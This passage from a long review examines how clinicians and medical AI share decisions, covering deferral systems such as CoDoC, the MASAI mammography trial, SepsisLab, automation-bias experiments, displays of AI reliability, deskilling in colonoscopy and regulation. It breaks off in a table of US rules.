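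CoDoC uses only the AI's score, so it can't identify images that clinicians in particular find hard or take the patient's age into account. Among women over 70, the AI's specificity was worse than the human reader's. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases to clinicians and recovered much of the lost specificity, but it did not outperform the reader.

CoDoC also assumes that clinicians will perform on deferred cases as they did in the past data, where they read independently of the AI. Automation bias would undermine this assumption if they could see the AI's answer, and even hiding the answer may change how they work. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. They had more false negatives than when they worked without any AI, although the increase appeared only among those who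 had not used AI before. These clinicians could still see the AI's other predictions, so clinicians who receive a deferred case with no AI output might respond differently.

### What CoDoC achieved on old records

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. In Britain two readers assess each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements (arbitration). Over 39 months, biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of the women.

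| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same false-negative rate. It also cut the number of human readings by 66%, from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The improvement in false positives is slightly smaller when calculated from the rounded figures in the table, where the rate falls from 3.9% to 3.1%, or by about a fifth. The setting that finds more cancers also produces about ten extra false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

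On one American dataset, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by about three points.

The researchers also tested five commercial systems that decided who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. They used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and kept half of these people for the final test. All five systems were better than the radiologists overall, but a reader who is worse on average can still be better on a particular group of cases. Deferring some X-rays to radiologists significantly improved three of the systems, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points with no significant loss of sensitivity.

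Deferral brought no such improvement for the two strongest systems. To test whether CoDoC was the cause, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed it up to ten deferral ranges and fitted them directly to the test answers. Even then, CoDoC hardly improved on the AI alone. The scores of those two systems evidently gave almost no indication of where radiologists would do better. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

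Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical", because nobody used CoDoC to decide who would read a real patient's scan. Later studies develop the method in other directions. *DeferredSeg* (2026) is about drawing outlines in medical scans, and its system can hand single pixels to one of several experts. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) examines why such systems may learn poorly when they can choose among several experts. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance changes over time, which would make a system like CoDoC rely on outdated estimates of that performance.

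### Predicting which cases will divide doctors

In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to predict disagreement among doctors directly from the image. They used retinal photographs that doctors had graded from 1 (no diabetic retinopathy) to 5 (the most severe form). On more than a fifth of the photographs, the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

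The researchers measured disagreement as the chance that two grades drawn at random from a photograph's grades would differ:

*U* = 1 − Σ *p*ₗ²

Here *p*ₗ is the share of doctors who gave grade *l*. *U* is 0 if all the doctors agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two grades.

One way to predict *U* is to train a model to predict the grades and then calculate *U* from its probabilities. Raghu and colleagues show that this overestimates disagreement when doctors have information the model lacks. Suppose two equal-sized groups of patients have identical photographs but different medical histories, and every doctor gives the first group grade 1 and the second group grade 3. The doctors never disagree, so *U* is 0 for every patient. A model given only the photograph lacks the history that distinguishes the groups, so it predicts each grade with probability 0.5, which gives a *U* of 0.5.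 A model trained to predict *U* directly would correctly predict 0.

This direct method worked slightly better in practice. It identified photographs with high disagreement with an AUC of 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the best two-step model. The researchers then used a smaller set in which specialists had discussed each photograph and agreed on a grade. The direct method predicted where the majority of individual grades would differ from that consensus with an AUC of 81.0%, compared with 79.0%. It ranked the photographs by difficulty about as well as five doctors' grades would have.

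A prediction that doctors will disagree is a reason to get more than one opinion rather than defer to a single doctor, because it suggests that the doctor's own expected loss is high. For some of these photographs, the specialists' agreed grade differed from the majority of individual grades, which suggests that discussion would help, although the consensus could also be wrong.

### Routing by cancer risk in the MASAI trial

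MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the higher-risk ones.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

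| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% less reading by radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed.

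The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The confidence interval ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.41). Lund University headed its account "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count (82 compared with 93) but is stronger than the trial can support. An 18% increase would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. The screening programme has to judge whether that risk is acceptable in return for 44% less reading.

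The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it does not show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so the published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards in the AI group. Without AI, some of the extra cancers might have appeared only after the two years of follow-up, and others might never have harmed the woman. Longer follow-up could help to tell these apart.

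MASAI did not test the deferral rule, because its software sorted women by how likely they were to have cancer, not by whether the AI or a radiologist would read the mammogram more accurately. If the AI is almost certain that a mammogram shows cancer, CoDoC may accept the AI's answer without a human reading, while MASAI's rule sends the mammogram to two radiologists. Every mammogram in the trial was read by at least one radiologist. The software's marks on the mammograms may also have improved the radiologists' reading, and the trial can't separate this effect from the effect of the routing.

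Routing by risk still has a sound basis, because high-risk mammograms include more cancers that a first reader could miss. In an earlier Swedish screening population, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* found 1.4 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with low AI scores and 13.6 per 1,000 with high scores. If the first reader misses the same share of cancers in both groups, a second reader has about ten times as many to find per mammogram in the high-score group.

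The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the MASAI trial used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Less experienced radiologists might miss more when they read low-risk mammograms without a second radiologist. Gommers said the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

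### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

A Spanish study published in March 2026 went further and tested a strategy in which no radiologist reads the low-risk mammograms. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and classified those scoring 1 to 7, about 70% of the total, as normal (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports results for 31,301 women. Compared with ordinary double reading, the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. The programme would therefore recall about seven more women for each additional cancer it found. Both rates rose with standard mammograms but were stable with tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles.

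The higher detection rate doesn't prove that leaving the low-risk mammograms unread was harmless. Radiologists had AI support for the high-risk mammograms, and the extra cancers they found there could outnumber any missed among the low-risk ones. In this paired study, the same mammograms also went through both strategies, so ordinary double reading could presumably still catch a cancer that the AI had classified as normal. Women would lose that protection if a hospital adopted the AI strategy alone. MASAI offers stronger evidence on missed cancers because it counted those that appeared over the following two years.

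The earlier Swedish study of old mammograms gives an idea of what radiologists might find in the unread group. If radiologists had skipped the mammograms with the two lowest of ten scores, they would have read 19% fewer without missing a cancer. Skipping those with scores of 1 to 5 would have meant reading 53% fewer and avoided 52 false alarms, but missed seven cancers, about a tenth of those that screening had found. A panel of radiologists judged six of the seven to be clearly visible.

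The AI was therefore no better than radiologists at reading those seven mammograms. The case for leaving the whole group unread depends on the value of radiologists' time, *t* in the deferral rule. Radiologists would have to read about 5,000 mammograms to find the seven cancers, or roughly 700 for each cancer. A programme with too few radiologists might find more cancers by using that time elsewhere. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* found a similar trade-off in a collection with many more cancers. Leaving mammograms with scores of 1 to 5 unread reduced the workload by 47% but missed 7% of the cancers that radiologists would have found.

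Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the Spanish researchers as saying that their strategy requires automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance. The image checks matter because no radiologist looks at the mammograms that the AI clears, so nobody would notice if one were blurred.

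### When a second reader helps

A second reader helps most when the two readers make different mistakes. In the English data used to test CoDoC, the first reader missed 37.3% of the cancers. If a second reader had missed the same share independently, both would have missed about 14% (0.373²), and at least one would have found the other 86%. Double reading with arbitration actually found 67.6%. Double reading was more useful for avoiding false alarms, cutting the false-positive rate from 7.2% to 3.9%.

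Several things could explain the gap between 86% and 67.6%. The second reader could see the first reader's opinion, and arbitrators may have overruled readers who had correctly suspected cancer. The count also included cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later, some of which may have been invisible on the original mammogram.

The effect also depends on what happens when readers disagree. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, the screening programme in Córdoba recalls a woman if either reader asks for it. This finds every cancer that either reader suspects, but it also keeps both readers' false alarms. If each reader wrongly recalls 5% of healthy women, independently of the other, the programme recalls almost 10% of them. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*,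 German programmes instead hold a conference when either reader is suspicious. The discussion can remove some false alarms, but it can also lead a reader who correctly suspected cancer to change their mind.

An AI could serve as the second reader of mammograms. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial that is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test this. The AI's value as a second reader will depend partly on how often it finds cancers that the human reader misses.

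If the uncertainty in the AI's diagnosis is inherent in the image, a doctor looking at the same image will be uncertain too, so handing over the case won't resolve it. A clinician who can examine the patient or order a test is in a better position, but the improvement comes from the new information.

### Ordering another test

*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which used AI to identify women who had a high risk of breast cancer despite a negative mammogram. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an additional MRI scan. The AI selected women for a different kind of image, so the benefit did not depend on anyone reading the original mammogram better.

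SepsisLab uses a model's uncertainty to suggest tests. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can kill within hours, but the standard test, a blood culture, takes at least eight. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) first interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used a commercial sepsis alert and mostly ignored it. One emergency physician said doctors who relied on the alert would usually be three to four hours late.

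SepsisLab estimates the probability *p* that a patient will have sepsis in four hours. It then measures its uncertainty with the entropy formula:

*e* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Entropy is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.69 with natural logarithms, and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. If entropy exceeds a chosen threshold, the system recommends laboratory tests. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it would recommend tests whenever *p* is between about 0.2 and 0.8.

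To choose the tests, the software fills in the missing results with many plausible values and recalculates the risk each time. The spread of these risks shows how much the missing results matter. For each missing test, the software then tries 500 possible results and calculates how much the spread would shrink on average. It lists the five tests with the largest expected reduction, and the clinician can click on one to preview its likely effect before ordering it.

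On historical hospital records, the model had an AUC of 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the software had selected. This is good evidence that a few well-chosen tests contain most of the information the model needs. But the software could choose only from tests that doctors had ordered for those patients, and a new patient may need a different test.

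Much less is known about how SepsisLab affects care. Zhang and colleagues showed it to the same six clinicians in sessions of about half an hour. All six responded well to the test recommendations, and one warned against showing too much information at once. The researchers did not measure whether the clinicians diagnosed sepsis faster or more accurately with it.

A test may also make a model more certain without helping the patient. Suppose a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 5%. If the probability is now 50% and a test could move it only to 30% or 70%, the doctor should treat either way, so waiting for the result only delays treatment. If the probability is 6% and a test could move it to 1% or 30%, the result may spare the patient an unnecessary treatment. With the threshold of 0.5, the entropy rule would request a test for the first patient (*e* = 0.69) but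 not for the second (*e* = 0.23). Developers could correct this by ranking tests by how often the result would change the treatment, and subtracting the harm of the test and the delay.

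## What makes clinicians rely on AI too much or too little?

A clinician who sees an AI system's answer has to decide how far to follow it. Clinicians often follow wrong answers, especially if they have little experience. They can also give too little weight to an AI that is more accurate than they are. In an experiment with 227 radiologists, AI predictions helped when the radiologist was unsure and did harm when the radiologist was confident that a finding was absent, so the predictions made no difference on average. Telling people how reliable the AI is on a given case helps them reject some of its errors, but they then accept more of the errors it makes with high confidence.

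### Four outcomes behind one average

A clinician relies on an AI appropriately if she accepts its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

| | Clinician accepts the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, call over-reliance on AI "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Automation bias leads to over-reliance. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, contrasts this bias with algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice.

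Clinicians can rely on AI too much even when it raises their average accuracy. Suppose dermatologists diagnose 80 of 100 lesions correctly on their own, and 88 with help from an AI that diagnoses 90 correctly. Their correct diagnoses rise from 71 to 85 on the 90 lesions the AI gets right, but fall from nine to three on the ten it gets wrong. Six patients who would have been diagnosed correctly are now misdiagnosed. If those six have melanomas and the 14 additional correct diagnoses only spare patients a needless excision, the weights from the earlier example (19 for a missed melanoma, 1 for a needless excision) give a loss of 114 units and a gain of 14.

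In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), an AI was right on 12 of 15 cases. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 53% to 67% after they saw its predictions, but it fell on each of the three cases the AI got wrong.

A clinician who agrees with a wrong AI isn't always over-relying on it, because they might have made the same mistake alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents reading breast images, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, which probably overstates the problem. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) counts reliance only when the person's final answer matches the AI's and differs from the answer they would have given alone. Researchers can use this stricter definition only if they know what the person would have answered without the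 AI.

The table also classifies clinicians' decisions by their results. A dermatologist who follows an AI that is correct on 95% of blurred photographs will sometimes accept a wrong answer, even if following it was the best choice. The four outcomes apply only if the clinician and the AI do the same task. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) points out that an AI may instead retrieve information or help to coordinate a team, which leaves no single answer to accept or reject.

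### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

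| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could mean a needless biopsy.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the radiologists would have done alone. The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures don't apply directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

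*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With only three readers at each level, this is weak evidence that experience protects readers from following wrong marks. Almost half of very experienced readers might still follow one on a different set of scans, as the most experienced radiologists did with more than half of the wrong suggestions on mammograms.

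An AI can also mislead readers by marking nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in which the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. They may never have felt any conflict between the AI's answer and their own judgement, because a reader who hasn't looked closely at a part of the image has no reason to feel unsure about it. Telling radiologists to override the AI when they have doubts would therefore not prevent this kind of error.

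Clinicians may rely on AI too much partly because they tend to defer to advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the researchers gave doctors advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it had. Other experiments have found that the source does matter, with some finding more deference to AI advice than to human advice and others finding less.

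### When confident radiologists did worse with AI

These studies compare readers by experience, which is a poor measure of how unsure a reader felt about a particular image. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured that uncertainty by having 227 radiologists use a slider to state the probability of each finding on chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with probabilities from Stanford's CheXpert AI model, with the patient's history, or with both. The researchers counted a finding as present if the average probability given by five chest specialists was above 50%.

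The AI matched the reference standard more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their answers about 18% of the way towards them, yet on average their answers were no closer to the standard. But seeing the patient's history reduced the average error by 4%.

The average combines opposite effects. AI predictions improved radiologists' answers when they had been unsure without AI, but worsened them when they had been confident that a finding was absent. The effect also depended on the AI's confidence. Predictions close to zero helped, while those in the middle of the range made radiologists less accurate.

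Part of the first pattern could arise without any AI. A radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice often gives two different numbers, and a less confident answer tends to follow a very confident one. If the first answer was right, the second will look worse. This can't explain the harm from uncertain predictions, because the researchers sorted those cases by the AI's score, not the radiologist's answer.

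To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log odds with AI = *b* × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the AI's prediction is if the finding is present than if it is absent. An ideal reader weights the AI's prediction and her own reading equally (*b* = *d* = 1) and counts only the new information in the prediction. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own reading (*b* < *d*), which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

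Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and would order follow-up above 30%. The AI gives a high probability because of a faint shadow that she has already taken into account. Its output adds no new information, so she should stay at 20%. If she instead treats it as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, her odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. Even if she gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by the square root of 4, reaches 33% and orders unnecessary follow-up.

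Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting the AI can't make a decision worse if it is the radiologist's only mistake. Her estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough, so she changes her decision only when she should. The harm comes from ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and her own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also finds conditions under which an informative AI prediction makes human decisions worse. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds that people underweight AI both in the radiologists' data and in its own experiment outside radiology.

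Radiologists can therefore give the AI too little weight on average and still make mistakes by following it. The mammography experiment found much stronger deference, perhaps because its AI gave a single definite rating after ten correct ones in a row, while the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw probabilities.

It is hard to predict which radiologists will benefit from AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a secondary analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues (2024), which found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without AI predicted the effect of AI help. This may be compatible with the finding that inexperienced readers follow wrong advice more. If they also follow right advice more, the gains and losses could cancel out. Either way, a hospital that gave AI only to its junior radiologists could see less benefit than it expected.

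"Worse" here means further from the five specialists' opinion, though the results held when the researchers included only cases where that opinion was clear. The AI is also old, first published in 2019. A more accurate model would leave less room for harm, but it would not help radiologists allow for the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

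### Deciding first or working alongside the AI

Language models give reasons in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, because confident wording can make an answer seem more certain than it is. It found no study that tested this directly.

There is evidence that errors in advice from large language models mislead physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors on three cases. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other. If the errors affected only the scores on those three cases, they lowered them by about 23 percentage points on average. All the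 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, so this much training evidently doesn't prevent over-reliance.

One possible safeguard is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared this with working alongside the AI from the start, using PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature. In 82 cases of rare hormone disorders, PULSE's first diagnosis was right 57% of the time, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 66% for the one senior specialist.

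Five junior specialists first diagnosed the cases alone, then read PULSE's output and diagnosed them again. On the second attempt they corrected between 35% and 47% of their errors. Six other doctors, three junior specialists and three residents, had PULSE's output from the beginning. Final accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% for those who decided first and 45% to 62% for those who worked alongside PULSE. The published percentages can be converted into the number of cases each doctor got right:

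| | Decided first (5 doctors) | Worked alongside PULSE (6 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Right when PULSE was right (47 cases) | 37 to 43 | 27 to 41 |
| Right when PULSE was wrong (35 cases) | 0 to 3 | 3 to 14 |

The doctors who decided before seeing PULSE's answer ended up closer to it, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Deciding first is a safeguard meant to have the opposite effect. Perhaps a doctor who has already made a diagnosis sees PULSE's answer as a judgement of it, while one who reads the case and the answer together treats PULSE as one more source. Junior specialists also had good reason to defer to PULSE, since it was much more accurate than they were.

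I would not choose a workflow on this evidence. Eleven doctors is a small sample, the two groups had different doctors, and half of the second group were residents, so individual differences could explain much of the table. The counts also don't show how many of the 35 cases the first group had diagnosed correctly before reading PULSE's output. Huang and colleagues write that doctors rarely gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong one, so most of those cases were probably too hard for everyone. We also can't tell whether the doctors who switched had been unsure. The researchers timed each diagnosis, but a doctor can spend a long time on a case and still be certain.

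A randomised trial of 70 clinicians by Everett and colleagues gives better evidence on whether the AI or the clinician should give an opinion first. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources such as reference websites. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. Either order seems to help if the AI is good, as it was here (it scored 90% alone). A hospital may still want clinicians to record a diagnosis first, because without that record it can't measure how often the AI leads them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

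### Showing how reliable the AI is

According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system produces its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did see probabilities, and the uncertain ones made them less accurate.

A developer can describe an AI's reliability in at least four ways: its overall accuracy, its confidence in the current answer, a set of possible diagnoses, or its accuracy on similar past cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends the last to physicians, based on an experiment with 272 participants. It says that showing accuracy on similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

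The participants in the original report, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), were American adults, not clinicians. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and asked them to guess whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. They chose income because it needs no expert knowledge, "unlike specialized fields like medical diagnosis".

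Each participant judged 40 people, and the AI was right about 32 of them. The researchers picked the eight errors so that the displayed confidence was suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. The figure for similar cases was also low in the first four and high in the other four. The last two columns below are estimates for a typical participant, calculated from the published regression.

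| What participants saw | Mean score | Accepted errors shown as reliable | Accepted errors shown as doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 84% | 63% |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 88% | 70% |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 94% | 50% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 91% | 48% |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy barely changed the score. It made people accept the AI's advice more often but didn't help them tell which advice to accept. The confidence score and the figure for similar cases both helped people accept more of the AI's right answers and fewer of the errors that came with a warning.

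But when the AI was wrong and looked reliable, both the confidence score and the figure for similar cases made people significantly more likely to accept its answer than if they had seen the answer alone. The figure for similar cases had a slightly smaller effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the 2026 article's claim about confident errors at best compares two displays that both made those errors harder to catch. Its abstract also leaves out that the confidence score produced the highest average.

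Several features of the experiment make it a poor guide to clinical practice. Participants learned the right answer after every case, which clinicians often don't. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so the comparison with it wasn't randomised. They also designed the experiment so that half of the errors had misleading scores. If most of an AI's serious errors came with high confidence, as may happen when it has learned a mistake its annotators shared, either display could do more harm than good.

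Tasks outside medicine have produced similar results. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), seeing the AI's predictions made people much more accurate, and seeing its uncertainty as well made them slightly more so. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, note that few researchers have compared well-calibrated confidence scores with badly calibrated ones, although the badly calibrated scores are the ones hospitals should worry about.

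An AI's accuracy on similar cases depends on which cases count as similar. Behzad and colleagues grouped people with a decision tree, a series of simple questions about age, work and so on. They trained the tree to predict where the AI would fail, and its predictions were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For skin lesions, a developer might group cases by body site and skin type, but some groups would contain very few cancers. For example, DERM's record on the two darkest skin types was based on only one cancer.

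Showing clinicians the past cases would let them judge how similar those cases are to the current one. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), examples of similar cases reduced over-reliance, while scores for how much each feature contributed to the prediction did not. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) say in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that explanations that highlight parts of an image give physicians no way to verify the AI's answer.

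An AI can convey doubt by listing several possible diagnoses, with a longer list indicating more doubt. Unlike a score of 70%, the list names the alternatives, but people may assume it is complete. In Noorani and colleagues' shape-counting experiment, people gave up a right answer more often when the AI's list left it out. A dermatologist might likewise give up a correct diagnosis of melanoma if the list omits it.

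### Should users see that the annotators disagreed?

All these displays describe the model. A developer could also show users how annotators disagreed, for example that three in ten dermatologists had called similar lesions malignant. A model trained on majority votes may report a 95% probability of "benign" for such a lesion. That score would encourage the clinician to accept the answer, and the annotators' split could be the only warning she gets. Showing the split would be most useful for the high-confidence errors that the other displays made harder to catch.

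Disclosure could also help clinicians who trust the AI too little. A radiologist who knows that ten specialists agreed on nearly all cases of a certain kind has a better reason to reconsider when the AI contradicts her. Disclosure would also show her where the AI's answer comes from, which the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study seem not to have taken into account.

The case against disclosing the annotators' votes is that clinicians would have one more number to interpret and could easily misread a share of votes as the chance of cancer. If the annotators disagreed because the photograph is ambiguous, the clinician can probably see the ambiguity herself and may count the same doubt twice. Behzad and colleagues cite research in which people who received too much information about a model followed its answers more often, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

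Clinicians may not want this information as a chart of votes either. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it. There were few interviews, but they suggest that a message such as "specialists often disagree about lesions like this, so consider a biopsy" would be more useful than the chart.

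The experiments described here can't settle the question because none of them showed clinicians how annotators had voted. A good test would randomly assign clinicians to see the AI's answer with a confidence score, with the annotators' split, or with neither. It would need enough cases with tissue results to fill all four cells of the reliance table. It should also include cancers that every annotator had missed, because seeing a unanimous vote could make clinicians more likely to accept the error.

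I think developers should start by warning clinicians about cases where annotators split over a dangerous diagnosis. These warnings would be rare, which limits the burden on clinicians, and ignoring one could seriously harm a patient. Showing the split for every case would give clinicians an extra number to read on many easy decisions they already get right.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Any display of AI output is designed on the assumption that clinicians can still judge the case without the AI. The most direct evidence that this ability may decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to point out possible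 growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients, workload or season may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The study also covered 19 experienced doctors for a few months, which is too short to tell whether the change lasts.

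Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully once they were used to having help, as the mammogram readers did when the AI marked nothing. A hospital could distinguish carelessness from lost skill by having doctors work without AI for several weeks. A quick recovery would suggest carelessness, because a lost skill would need practice to return.

Spotting a growth on a moving image is also different from weighing up a differential diagnosis, so these figures are weak evidence for how fast a dermatologist's judgement would decline, if at all. The hospital still has reason to check, because clinicians who get worse at reading cases alone will reject fewer of the AI's errors, and average accuracy with AI could stay high for years while that happens.

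## What do regulators and reporting standards require?

As of October 2026, some of the most detailed official advice about annotators comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but developers are not legally required to follow it. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they won't apply to most medical devices until August 2028 and may change before then. Britain is still deciding on its rules.

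| | Binding now | Adopted, not yet applicable | Guidance | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Device law, with special rules for image-analysis software | – | Reader studies; clinical decision support | Guidance on AI-enabled devices (draft) |
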